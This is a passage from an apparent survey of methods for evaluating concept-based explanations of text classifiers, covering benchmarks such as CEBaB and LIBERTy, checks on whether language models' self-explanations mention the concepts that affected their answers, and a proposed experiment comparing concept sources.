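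Across five models, the best methods overall looked up matching texts using representations from a model fine-tuned on the same dataset. In CEBaB, looking up a similar review was also hard to beat. The five-model comparison also included concept attribution, the family in which Toker and colleagues place TCAV and ConceptSHAP. They still see substantial room for improvement.

They also found that fine-tuned models followed the effects built into the data, while some large language models, such as GPT-4o, hardly reacted to demographic concepts. They suggest that safety training after pretraining likely explains this weak reaction. A low concept score for race may therefore be correct for such a model, and researchers should not assume that it reacts to group names as strongly as the older toxicity classifiers did.

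### Explanations that a model gives of itself

A large language model can also state its reasons, which takes far less work than computing a CAV. To check such statements, *Walk the Talk?* (2025) removes or replaces concepts in a question and estimates how much each one affects the model's answer. It then compares this effect with how often the model's explanations mention the concept. In a sample that the researchers checked, explanations for questions about social stereotypes typically referred to people's behaviour and not to their identity. If changing the identity nevertheless changes the answer, the explanation has omitted a concept that affected the answer.

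The method lets a concept's effect differ between questions and reports each effect with a range that has a 90% probability of containing it. This is more informative than an average alone, because a mention of gender could make an answer more likely in one question and less likely in another.

### Can people predict the classifier better?

An explanation can be accurate without being useful, and a direct test of usefulness is to ask people to predict the classifier's output with and without the explanation. The small studies of automatically discovered concepts used this test, with contradictory results for ConceptSHAP. *ConSim* replaces the human participants with language models, which makes it practical to compare many methods. However, a list of words that helps a language model may not help a moderator.

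These studies asked participants to predict labels for ordinary texts, which they can often guess by reading. Edited pairs would make a harder test. One could show people a review, the classifier's rating of it and a concept explanation, and ask how the rating will change if the review is edited to make the waiter friendly. Participants who know only that service matters could guess the direction of the change, so a useful explanation would have to improve their estimate of its size. CEBaB and LIBERTy use formulas to compare explanations with the effects of changing a concept, and do not ask people to predict those effects.

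### No common test of the concept sources

None of these studies, from the basketball interviews to LIBERTy, defines the same concept with annotated texts, topics and templates, then tests all three definitions on one classifier. Their published results can't be used to compare the definitions either, because they measure different things. Oved and colleagues correlated topics with predictions, Yeh and colleagues measured how much accuracy their concepts preserved, and the abuse and template studies counted how often a logit rises. The HateCheck comparison tested three classifiers in two ways, but all its concept vectors came from templates.

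The same kind of score on the same classifier can change between studies. The toxicity classifier's scores for negative sentences about groups changed between 2022 and 2023, even though both studies used templates. A similar gap between an annotated concept in one paper and a template concept in another would therefore not show which source is better.

CEBaB would allow a fair comparison. For opinions of food, a researcher could build one CAV from reviews that people labelled as positive or negative about the food, one from "The food was [word]" with positive and negative adjectives, and one from sentence pairs written by a language model. A fourth, based on a topic model, could use reviews with a large and a small share of a food topic, though it would probably separate reviews that discuss food from those that don't, the same fault that affected the adapted TCAV. With the same formula,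 classifier and test reviews for each CAV, the researcher could check which one best predicts the observed effects of the edits. Abraham and colleagues have released the dataset and their trained classifiers, so the experiment would need little new annotation.
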